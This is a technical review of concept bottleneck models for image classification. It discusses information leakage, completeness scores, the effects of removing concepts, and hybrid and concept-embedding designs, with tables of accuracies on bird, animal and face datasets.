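With per-image labels, rounding the joint CBM's scores to yes/no lowered accuracy by only 5.1 points, to 52.1%. That is still well above the 37.5% that classifiers reached from the workers' own answers, so most of the accuracy above 37.5% does not depend on the exact values of the scores. Some of it may be legitimate, since workers' mistakes make the 37.5% too low. The rest must come from yes/no predictions that follow the species more closely than the visible attributes do. Comparing a soft CBM with a hard one therefore underestimates leakage.

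With per-image labels, a probe on the CEM's concept scores fell 15.3 points short of the model's own accuracy, while a probe on its internal vectors matched that accuracy. A user who reads only the concept scores therefore sees only part of what determines the CEM's prediction.

The joint CBM also has a gap of this kind, 1.0 point with per-image labels and 3.6 points with species-level labels. Its f takes only the scores as input, so the gap probably reflects a difference in training. The CBM learned f together with the backbone, whereas the researchers fitted the probe afterwards.

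### Where the species information comes from

To trace how this information enters the scores, the researchers replaced the concept predictor's usual backbone, whose features can draw on most or all of the photograph, with BagNets, which compute each feature from a small square patch. Each concept score came from the single patch that best matched the concept. The researchers trained most of these models only on the species-level concept labels, without any label loss. They then used a linear probe to measure how much the scores revealed about the species.

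| What each feature covers | Training | Concept accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Joint with the label | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so a patch 33 pixels wide might show a beak but not the whole bird. Restricting the features to such patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. The ResNet50 scores must therefore have contained a lot of information from the rest of the image that helped identify the species but mattered much less for predicting the attributes.

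Results from the smaller patches are harder to interpret because these patches also hide the attributes. A 9-pixel patch cannot show a wing pattern, and a concept accuracy of 76.2% is below the roughly 80% that a model would get by always answering "absent". The drops to 32% and 16% therefore reflect the loss of both hidden cues and the concepts.

With 33-pixel patches, adding the label loss through joint training raised probe accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Concept AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no", also fell from 83% to 72%, so a shift in that cut-off cannot explain the whole decline. In this model, the label loss improved species recognition by making the scores describe their concepts less accurately.

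Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of design choices in their ablation. For example, they tried joint training only with 33-pixel patches, so its effect on a ResNet50 in the same design is unknown. A BagNet also differs from a ResNet50 in more than patch size. The researchers therefore present the results as evidence of how species information enters the scores, not as an exact breakdown of a CBM's accuracy by cause.

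They also take the most restricted model's 43% accuracy as a sign that they have closed the main routes for leakage, since it is close to the 37.5% achievable from the workers' answers. But that comparison mixes two kinds of labels, because the 43% model learned from species-level labels, whose true values would identify every species. The same design trained on per-image labels reached only 25%, well below 37.5%.

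A separate experiment supports the idea that the scores act together as a feature vector. In a standard CBM, each score is the product of the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. The angle shows how well the image matches the concept, but it explained only 0.3% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, while task accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Some of the drop in task accuracy may instead occur because fixing the lengths confines every score to the range from −1 to 1, which makes it harder for f to choose confidently among 200 species.

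### Hiding the part that a concept describes

If a score for "black wings" depends on the wings, it should fall when someone hides them. The researchers blurred the relevant body part in photographs where a concept was present, and compared the fall in the concept's score with the effect of blurring a random area. They tested the CEM and the 33-pixel model without label loss, but not the ordinary joint CBM.

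In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area. The CEM's scores run from 0 to 1 and fell by only 0.034, barely more than with a random blur. Yet the same blurring changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the CEM had relied on the blurred part to name the species even though its concept score hardly changed.

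Even the 33-pixel model often relied on the wrong part of the image. Blurring the head lowered its scores for head concepts by an average of 0.755, but blurring other body parts lowered its scores for the concepts that describe those parts by only 0.135. For 80% of head concepts, the patch that produced the score lay close to the head, but for body concepts only 18% of patches lay close to the body. A bird's head is a good guide to its species, and with species-level labels the species determines every other attribute. Training on per-image labels made the shares more even, at 59% for the head and 46% for the body. This kind of leakage can occur even with high concept accuracy and hard scores, because the model can output the correct value using the wrong evidence.

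### Is leakage always a fault?

Parisini and colleagues treat leakage as a failure of the design. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts express. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes clues about the spread, a doctor cannot check the model's reasoning. Correcting the grade may then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

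Almudévar and colleagues agree, and propose a remedy that acts on the scores during training. Their "minimal" CBM adds a penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. They measure leakage by how much the scores reduce uncertainty about a withheld attribute, beyond what the true concepts reveal. On Shapes3D, the scores of an ordinary CBM removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about properties relevant to the label and 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which is irrelevant to the label. The strongest penalty reduced both figures to zero, but task accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss is acceptable because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts.

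Their results on photographs are weaker. On CUB, the strongest penalty reduced the leakage measure from 3.8% to 2.4% and lowered task accuracy by about 4 points. The drop in leakage was not much larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty reduced the measure only from 18.5% to 17.6% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. A mild penalty on CUB left accuracy at 78.3%, slightly above the black-box baseline. The results on synthetic images show clearly that leakage can sustain accuracy, but the results on photographs do not establish how much of a typical CBM's accuracy depends on it.

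*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept sets are usually incomplete, and a model that uses only an incomplete set must lose accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. Sufficiency means that the model preserves all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. Localization means that the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept.

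His main evidence comes from a version of CUB with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independent CBM reached 47.6% accuracy on it, while a hybrid model, which gives f another 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 concepts, reached 73.3%. The two predicted concepts equally well, with AUCs of 93.9% and 93.7%. The hybrid was also more accurate over the course of interventions, but this required an extra training loss, which recomputes the label loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. When trained with this loss, even joint CBMs that pass on raw scores improved as users corrected more concepts, whereas some leaky models trained without it hardly responded to corrections.

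Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid and the independent CBM shared 4.3 of the five on average, almost as many as two independent CBMs from different training runs. He concludes that the hybrid uses the concepts much as the independent CBM does. The concepts did keep their role, but they explain only part of the hybrid's accuracy. The comparison ignores the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, and the hybrid's advantage of nearly 26 points suggests that this effect is large.

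Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga himself, later proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that his two conditions do not guarantee that corrections help. They constructed cases in which localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet replacing a wrong concept with the true one makes the prediction much worse. This is because f may use the leaked information differently depending on the concept's value, so correcting the concept also changes how f uses its other inputs.

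The proof shows only that such harm is possible, but in their experiments Verghese and colleagues found that harm from corrections was associated with incomplete concept sets. The extra loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends reduced the harm when users corrected every concept but did not reliably prevent it when they corrected only a few, which is more realistic. Adding a penalty for any correction that raises the label loss greatly reduced the problem without lowering task or concept accuracy.

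Parisini, Almudévar and their colleagues treat a small accuracy gap on an incomplete concept set as a warning that the model has bypassed its concepts, and a larger gap as what may be the real loss of accuracy from relying on them. Espinosa Zarlenga aims for a small gap, provided that corrections still improve the predictions. On the 22-attribute bird task, 47.6% is therefore the better guide to the accuracy the concepts can support on the first view, while 73.3% is the accuracy of a model worth using on the second. Under either view, the 73.3% figure does not show that 22 attributes are enough to identify a bird.

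## Measuring completeness and the effect of removing concepts

One way to find out whether 22 attributes are enough to identify a bird is to predict the species from the attributes alone, and compare the accuracy with that of a network that sees the whole photograph. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this comparison into a completeness score:

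η = (S − a) / (R − a)

Here R is the accuracy of a trained reference network, a is the accuracy of random guessing, and S is the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the concept scores alone. Completeness is 0 when the concepts predict the label no better than guessing, and 1 when they predict it as well as the network does.

Yeh and colleagues designed the completeness score to explain existing networks, not to evaluate CBMs. They define a concept as a direction in the activation space of one of the network's layers, and an input's concept score measures how closely its activations match that direction. A small second network, the decoder, converts the concept scores back into activations, which the remaining layers of the original network use to make a prediction. Four concepts that the method discovered in a film-review classifier had a completeness score of 0.97. The classifier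 was right 90% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time, so this score corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% using the four concepts.

The score is closely related to the information term of the accuracy gap. If the concept scores are the true concept values and the reference network is the black-box baseline, then S = B and R = U, so 1 − η = (U − B) / (U − a). The amount by which the score falls below 1 is then the information term divided by the baseline's accuracy above guessing.

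### Eight classes and three concepts

Suppose there are eight equally common classes, each with a different code of three yes/no concepts, from 000 to 111. The true concept values identify every class. Without the third concept, the classes share codes in pairs (000 and 001 both become 00), so the best possible accuracy is 50%. Without the second concept as well, four classes share each code and the best possible accuracy is 25%. With no concepts, it is 12.5%.

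If the reference network is perfect, removing one concept lowers the completeness score from 1 to (50 − 12.5) / (100 − 12.5) = 0.43. The table also gives the conditional entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty that remains about the label once the concepts are known:

H(Y | C) = −Σ P(c) Σ P(y | c) log₂ P(y | c)

The first sum runs over concept combinations and the second over labels.

| Concepts left | Best accuracy | Completeness score | Conditional entropy | Share of label information kept |
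|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1 | 0 bits | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.43 | 1 bit | 67% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.14 | 2 bits | 33% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 3 bits | 0% |

Each removal adds one bit of uncertainty but halves the accuracy. The first lowers it by 50 percentage points, the second by 25 and the third by 12.5, although the three concepts are interchangeable. To credit concepts fairly, Yeh and colleagues average each one's contribution to the completeness score over every order in which the concepts could be added. In this example, each concept receives a third of the score.

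Accuracy can fall even more abruptly. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a label that is "yes" when an odd number of concepts are true, with each concept true half the time, independently of the others. The full set of concepts scores 1, but removing any one lowers the score to 0, however many remain, because the missing concept determines whether the count is odd or even.

### How the reference network and decoder affect the score

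A weak reference network raises the score. If the network in the eight-class example were right only 60% of the time, the same two concepts would score 0.79 instead of 0.43.

This effect can be large, as a face-recognition task shows. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) defined 256 classes by the combinations of eight yes/no facial attributes, then trained CBMs on only six of the attributes. Any set of values for those six fits four classes, so a predictor given the true values can be right at least 25% of the time. The black-box baseline reached only 26.8%. The six attributes would therefore score at least 0.93 and look nearly complete with the baseline as the reference, whereas a perfect reference would lower that minimum to 0.25.

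The baseline did poorly because it had to get all eight attributes right. If its errors were independent, 85% accuracy on each attribute would give about 27% overall. The accuracy gap was correspondingly small, 2.6 points for a hard CBM and 1.7 for a soft one, even though the concept set omitted a quarter of the code.

Using the true labels as the reference, instead of a network's predictions, avoids this problem because R is then 100%. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that the score can then measure how well concepts explain a dataset, independently of any network. When the reference is a network, the score can exceed 1, because the concepts may predict the label better than the network does.

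S is a theoretical maximum, but researchers report the accuracy of whichever decoder they trained, so the reported value also depends on the decoder. Yeh and colleagues used one hidden layer of 500 units, followed by the reference network's own final layers. A simpler decoder can make a complete set of concepts look useless. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CBMs with a linear label predictor on a task whose label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts holds. The two concepts fully determine the label, yet the hard and soft CBMs both reached only 51% accuracy.

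For a single yes/no concept and a yes/no prediction, no decoder is necessary. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, use the network's own predictions h in place of the true labels, code "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, and show that

S = ½ + ½ Σ P(c) · |E[h | c]|

where E[h | c] is the average prediction for a given concept value. Suppose 20% of images show stripes, and a network answers "zebra" for 90% of striped images and 5% of the rest. The two averages are 0.8 and −0.9, so S = ½ + ½ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 94%. This is the share of images for which the rule "zebra if striped" gives the same answer as the network. But always answering "not a zebra" would match the network 78% of the time. When classes are this uneven, setting a to 50% gives credit to concepts that carry no information.

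Feng and colleagues also point out that completeness measures whether concepts are sufficient for a prediction, not whether they are necessary. A complete set may therefore include many concepts that could be removed. Feng and colleagues measure necessity separately, by how often a concept is present when the network predicts the class.

The concept scores of Yeh and colleagues are continuous, so they can also leak information beyond the named concepts. If a layer has 512 units, the scores for any 512 independent directions are enough to reconstruct its activations exactly, whatever the directions mean. Yeh and colleagues trim low scores, which removes some of this information, but a high completeness score still doesn't show that the named concepts themselves are sufficient. Testing that requires the concepts' true values.

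### What conditional entropy adds and misses

Conditional entropy can be computed without a reference network or a decoder, because it depends only on how labels and concepts occur together. It also gives a minimum size for a concept set. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so the set needs at least eight yes/no concepts.

Entropy does not translate directly into accuracy, because the accuracy gap depends only on the probability of the most likely class, whereas entropy depends on the whole distribution. If the concepts narrow the label down to two equally likely classes, the best accuracy is 50% and the entropy is 1 bit. If they leave one class with a probability of 50% and four others with 12.5% each, the best accuracy is still 50% but the entropy is 2 bits.

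Entropy is also hard to estimate for a long list of concepts. If no two of the 4,796 bird photographs in the usual training split had the same 112 answers, simple counting would give a conditional entropy of zero. This would happen even if the workers had answered at random, because each list of answers would belong to only one photograph and therefore one species.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated a related quantity, the mutual information between a model's concept representation and the label. Subtracting it from the label's entropy gives the conditional entropy of the label given the representation. Their method adds random noise to the representation, and the estimate depends on the amount. The estimate also measures the information about the label in the model's scores or vectors, including any leakage, rather than in the true concepts.

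### The relevance metric in CBM-Suite

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a different use of entropy, as part of a framework called CBM-Suite. They want to assess a concept set before training a CBM on it. Their metric, Goodness of Concepts, relies on a vision-language model such as CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The calculation has three steps:

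1. Measure the similarity between an image and the text of each concept, subtract the mean similarity in the training data and divide by the standard deviation. The result for concept j is cⱼ.
2. Convert the results into shares that sum to 1: pⱼ = exp(cⱼ) / Σ exp(cₖ).
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, and average it over all images.

Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out in each image, and Tapli and colleagues treat this as a sign that the concept set is relevant. A second version averages the similarities over all images of a class before computing the entropy. Larger sets have higher entropy, so Tapli and colleagues include only the 100 concepts with the highest values, which makes the maximum ln 100 = 4.61.

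They compared relevant concepts with terms from Roman law and with random strings of letters. For CUB, the relevant concepts were the human-annotated attributes. The language model GPT-3 generated those for ImageNet100 (100 categories of objects and animals) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene). The table gives the average entropy per image, with the vision-language model in brackets.

| Concept set | ImageNet100 (SAIL) | Places365 (SAIL) | CUB (SAIL) | CUB (CLIP) |
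|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.660 | 3.077 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law terms | 4.504 | 4.505 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.566 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

In Tapli and colleagues' results, Roman law terms had lower entropy than the relevant concepts in four of the twelve combinations of dataset and vision-language model, though often by a small margin. These four results contradict the paper's statement that relevant concepts achieve the lowest entropy across all datasets and models. One of them was for CLIP on bird photographs, where the relevant concepts were bird attributes. With SAIL, the relevant concepts had the lowest entropy on all three datasets.

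More seriously, the metric doesn't test whether the concepts distinguish between classes. Suppose 200 bird species fall into 20 groups of ten, and one concept stands out for each group. The entropy would be low in both versions of the metric, but a classifier given only the group could correctly identify at most 10% of birds.

A concept set can also appear to improve when it loses essential information. In the eight-class example, standardising the true concept values gives +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". If the calculation always uses the two highest values, the average entropy is 0.57 with all three concepts and 0.53 after removing one. The metric improves slightly, while the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Goodness of Concepts may help detect words unrelated to the images, but it cannot replace the completeness score.

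### Redundant concepts

The concepts in a real set usually overlap. A bird with a black belly, for example, often has a black breast and black underparts too. Suppose, in the eight-class example, that each of the three concepts is joined by two more that always take the same value, making three groups of three. There are still only eight codes, each now nine digits long. The best possible accuracy depends on how many groups still have at least one concept, so the order of removal matters.

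| Concepts removed | Best order | Average over random choices | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 82% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 65% | 25% |
| 7 | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Whatever the order, the first two removals don't reduce accuracy, because each group has three members. In the best order, six of the nine concepts can be removed without reducing accuracy. In the worst order, the third removal eliminates a whole group and halves the accuracy. A removal curve can therefore start flat and fall steeply later.

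A useful ranking has to be based on what each concept adds to those that remain, measured again after every removal. Ranking the nine concepts individually would not reveal the best order, because each provides one bit of information about the class on its own but adds nothing once its two duplicates are known.

Duplicates also help f tolerate mistakes by the concept predictor g, a benefit that disappears when the true concepts are known. Suppose g gets each concept right 90% of the time, with independent errors. With nine concepts, f can take a majority vote within each group. Each vote is right 97.2% of the time, and all three are right 91.8% of the time. With only one concept per group, all three concepts are right 72.9% of the time. Removing the six duplicates therefore leaves the completeness score at 1 but lowers the CBM's accuracy by about 19 points.

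### Removal experiments on birds and animals

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on random fractions of the 112 CUB attributes, using five random subsets for each fraction. Their CBMs used joint training, with a linear label predictor and a ResNet-34 backbone. With all 112 attributes and five random seeds, the hard CBM reached 67.1% accuracy, the soft CBM 73.0% and the black-box baseline 73.4%. Both CBMs lost accuracy as the number of attributes fell, while concept embedding models lost much less. The paper plots these losses as curves without a table of values, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

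*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (October 2026) gives exact accuracies for two smaller concept sets, which keep 22 of the 112 bird attributes and 9 of the 85 attributes in Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2). The AwA2 subset follows a 2025 procedure by some of the same researchers. One of the models is a stochastic CBM, which represents correlations between concepts but still passes only yes/no values to f. The accuracies in the table are averages over three random seeds. The last three rows apply the two-term split to the hard CBM, using the linear classifier's accuracy as an estimate of B.

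| | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy gap of the hard CBM | −1.0 points | 16.9 points | 0.6 points | 24.3 points |
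| Information term | −31.4 points | −20.1 points | −7.1 points | 16.3 points |
| Prediction term | 30.4 points | 37.0 points | 7.7 points | 8.0 points |

Both datasets use class-level labels, so the linear classifier's errors come almost entirely from classes with identical concept labels. Its 84.9% accuracy on the 22 bird attributes implies that the 200 species have roughly 170 different combinations of those attributes.

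For the animals, missing information explains nearly all of the drop in the CBM's accuracy. Removing 76 attributes lowered the accuracy from true concepts by 23.8 points and the hard CBM's accuracy by 24.1, so the prediction term barely changed.

For the birds, the accuracy from true concepts fell by 15.1 points, but the hard CBM's accuracy fell by 21.8. The remaining attributes were not much harder to predict, since the average concept AUC fell only from 97.8% to 97.0%. A likely reason for the extra drop is lost redundancy. With 112 attributes, f can often classify a bird correctly even when several predictions are wrong, but with 22 there are fewer correct predictions to compensate for an error. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

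The bird results also show why a completeness score needs a suitable reference. With a perfect reference, the 22 attributes score 0.85. With the black-box baseline as the reference, they score 1.31, which suggests that they contain more than enough information, although the hard CBM lost more than 20 points. The score exceeds 1 because the species-level attribute labels contain more information about the species than the network extracts from the photograph. The nine animal attributes score 0.76 with a perfect reference and 0.82 with the baseline.

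The black-box baseline had 20 more hidden units than there were concepts, so it shrank from 132 units in the full bird experiment to 42 in the reduced one. Its accuracy fell by 3.8 points, even though it never uses the concepts. If the wider baseline's 68.6% were the reference for both experiments, the gap with 22 attributes would be 20.7 points instead of 16.9.

### Which concepts the experiments remove

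The two bird experiments also remove attributes differently. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose individual attributes at random, so a set might lose "black belly" but keep "white belly" and "brown belly". The 22-attribute set keeps 7 of 28 whole groups, including breast colour, bill shape and wing shape, and drops every attribute in the others. For the same number of attributes, removing whole groups probably lowers accuracy more than removing individual attributes, because a model can often infer a missing attribute from the others in its group. Comparing the two accuracies cannot test this, because the experiments use different backbones and training schemes.

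Tapli and colleagues compared random removal with removal guided by their entropy metric, using a concept set made up of 75% CUB attributes and 25% random words. Guided removal repeatedly dropped the concept whose removal lowered entropy most, so it necessarily produced lower entropy than random removal. They did not report its effect on accuracy. They state that random words made up 17.9% of the concepts removed under guidance and 13.7% of those removed at random. The second figure is puzzling, because random removal should give about 25%. If the percentages are shares of the removed concepts, as they appear to be, guided removal mostly discarded genuine attributes.

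The synthetic experiments of Almudévar and colleagues come closer to removing the most informative concepts, since they kept only weak predictors of the label. Their hard CBM fell more than 70 points short of the black-box baseline. They did not compare this with random removal, so the results show that losing the informative concepts can greatly reduce accuracy, but not how much more than losing the same number at random.

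### Why soft models can have flatter curves

Leakage can replace the information that a removed concept used to provide. A synthetic task from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues illustrates this. The label is "yes" when the sum of two hidden numbers is positive. Two concepts indicate only whether each number is positive, and a third is irrelevant. If both numbers have the same sign, the concepts determine the label. If the signs differ, which happens half the time, the sum is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best possible accuracy from the true concepts is therefore 75%.

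The hard CBM reached 77.8%, close to that limit, and the soft CBM reached 98.4%, almost the same as the black-box baseline's 98.5%. A soft score can encode a number's size as well as whether it is positive, and f can use the sizes to predict the sign of the sum. If only the soft model were tested, the missing information would appear to have almost no effect on accuracy.

The one-sign knee models of Margeloiu and colleagues showed the same pattern. The curve was much flatter for the joint CBM than for the independent one.

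Soft models do not always have flat curves, however. The soft CBM of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues lost accuracy as they removed bird attributes, possibly because their training limited leakage. They gave the concept loss a weight of 5, compared with 0.01 in the joint bird model of Koh and colleagues, so training penalized the model much more for distorting the scores to help the label predictor.

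Hard models give a cleaner test, although their mistakes can still leak some information. Combining results from different papers gives a rough removal curve for hard CBMs on birds. The accuracy gap was −1.0 points with all 112 attributes, 1.9 points with 12 of 27 attribute groups (in the autoregressive hard CBM of Almudévar and colleagues), and 16.9 points with 7 of 28 groups. The models and backbones differ, so these three results cannot establish the exact shape of the curve. But they fit the pattern expected from redundant concepts, in which removing more than half of the groups widens the gap only a little, and removing still more widens it a lot.

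## Models that add capacity beside the concepts

With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, a hard CBM was about 17 points less accurate than its black-box baseline. Annotating more attributes would help, but researchers have also tried letting the label predictor f use more than the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that this extra capacity is necessary because complete concept annotations are costly and rare, and a model limited to an incomplete set loses accuracy. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that this loss gives people less reason to deploy CBMs.

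In most models with added capacity, the named concepts no longer fully determine the label. Two photographs with the same concept scores can get different labels, whereas an ordinary CBM always gives them the same one.

### Unlabelled units and concept vectors

A hybrid CBM adds unlabelled units alongside the concept scores and passes both to f. No concept loss applies to these units, so they can encode anything that helps predict the label.

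Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted to tie the extra capacity to individual concepts. Their concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors of m numbers for each concept i. One vector, ĉᵢ⁺, represents the concept as present and the other, ĉᵢ⁻, represents it as absent. A scoring layer reads both vectors and outputs the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in that proportion:

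ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

The label predictor f, a linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

Suppose a CEM gives "black wings" a probability of 0.9 in two photographs. The "absent" vector is (0, −2) in both, but the "present" vector is (4, 2) in the first and (1, 5) in the second, so the mixtures are (3.6, 1.6) and (0.9, 4.3). A user sees 0.9 both times, but f receives different numbers and can predict different species. To correct a concept, the user sets its probability to 1 or 0. Setting it to 1 here gives f the vectors (4, 2) and (1, 5), which still differ.

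The 2022 experiments compared CEMs and hybrids with ordinary CBMs. On birds and faces, each vector had 16 numbers, so f received 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers for a bird. The hybrid's bottleneck was the same size, and the black-box baseline used the hybrid's architecture without the concept loss.

| Task | Black-box baseline | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two concepts | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
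| Sign of a sum | 98.5% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Two arrows | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Faces, 6 concepts | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

The added capacity nearly closed the gap on all three synthetic tasks, but the concepts did not always cause the gap. In the "exactly one" task, the ordinary CBMs failed only because a linear f cannot express the rule. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) explains how unlabelled units solve this problem. One unit can encode "the first concept but not the second" and another can encode the reverse, so f only has to add them.

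The arrow task combines both problems. Its label is "yes" when two random arrows point less than 90° apart, and each concept records which side of a fixed line one of the arrows falls on. Arrows on the same side are less than 90° apart 75% of the time, compared with 25% for arrows on opposite sides. The best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, B, is therefore 75%. Of the soft CBM's 49.4-point gap, 22.6 points come from missing information and 26.8 from prediction. A nonlinear f might have recovered much of the 26.8 points without any extra information about the arrows.

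On the face task, the concept labels cover six of the eight attributes that define the 256 classes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the CEM's advantage over the baseline there as 5%. The two models' accuracies differ by 3.8 points. The hybrid gained almost as much, so the paired vectors are probably not the main reason for the improvement. The baseline had the same capacity but was trained without the concept labels, which give a network direct feedback on those six attributes.

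A small improvement on each attribute is enough to produce this result. If errors on the eight attributes were independent, the CEM's 30.6% would correspond to 86.2% accuracy per attribute, compared with 84.8% for the baseline.

On birds, the CEM's advantage over the black-box baseline was smaller in later experiments. It was 3.7 points in 2022 and 1.9 points in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (70.5% to 68.6%). In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), where the baseline was much stronger, the two were nearly level at 81.8% and 81.7%.

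A CEM's accuracy also depends little on how many concepts it has. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept a random 28 of the 112 bird attributes, the CEM's accuracy fell only from 77.1% to 76.8%. The hybrid reached 77.2% with 28 attributes, higher than with all 112, although its accuracy with the full set was very uncertain (95% interval 64.3% to 77.7%). For either design, a small accuracy gap is therefore almost no evidence of whether the named concepts are sufficient.

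### How the models respond to corrections

In the 2022 experiments, the hybrid CBM's accuracy hardly changed as the researchers corrected more of its concepts, and even the ordinary CBMs overtook it after several corrections. Deliberately wrong corrections did not lower its accuracy much either. Both results suggest that f was relying mainly on the unlabelled units.

The CEM responded much more strongly to corrections, partly because of a training method called RandInt. At each training step, RandInt replaces each predicted concept probability with the true value 25% of the time, so f learns to use corrected vectors. On faces, the CEM gained more from corrections than ordinary CBMs did. On birds, where the full attribute list identifies the species, soft CBMs trained jointly or independently tended to gain more than the CEM from right corrections but lost accuracy faster from wrong ones.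 RandInt did not bring the hybrid up to the CEM's level, but a different training loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed in 2026 made hybrids responsive to corrections.

Correcting a model's concept scores can improve its predictions even if the scores do not explain those predictions. In the bird audit, Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct a concept embedding model's predictions from its concept scores alone.

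Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a separate measure of interpretability, the concept alignment score, which groups images by their representation of a concept and checks whether the images in each group share the same true value for it. On birds, the CEM scored highest at 86.1%, but the black-box baseline scored 82.1%, above the soft CBM's 80.8%. The researchers suspect the baseline did well because many attributes occur only in certain species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by attribute. A high score on birds is therefore weak evidence that the vectors represent the concepts they are named after. On faces, where the attributes are spread evenly across classes, the CEM led the baseline by more, 79.5% to 71.7%.

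### Fitting a residual predictor

The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues starts from a network that someone has already trained. Let h be the network's features for an image and W a matrix with one row for each concept. The concept scores are Wh, and a linear classifier A turns them into class scores. In the hybrid version, PCBM-h, a second linear layer R reads the features directly and learns to predict what the concept classifier misses:

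class scores = AWh + Rh = (AW + R)h

*Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that post-hoc CBMs without R are often much less accurate than standard networks. With R, the model can represent any linear classifier on the features, because R can equal the difference between that classifier and AW. It can therefore match a linear probe even if the concepts have nothing to do with the task. A small gap to the probe shows that the features are informative and that R fits well, but it is not evidence about the concepts.

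Correcting a concept in PCBM-h changes AWh but leaves Rh, and any evidence in it for the mistaken concept, as it was.

The residual stochastic CBM of October 2026 addresses this problem by updating the residual when a user corrects a concept. It treats the scores for the concepts and for 20 unlabelled residual units as draws from one joint normal distribution, and predicts the means and covariances for each image. With one concept and one residual unit, a correction changes the mean of the residual score by

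(covariance ÷ variance of the concept score) × change in the concept score.

If the concept score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the residual score, raising the concept score from −1 to 2 raises the expected residual score by 1.5. The model then samples a yes/no value from each score and passes these values to f. An additional intervention loss penalises label errors that remain after every concept is set to its true value and the residual units have adjusted.

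The table compares this model with the stochastic CBM it extends, which has no residual units, and with a CEM.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
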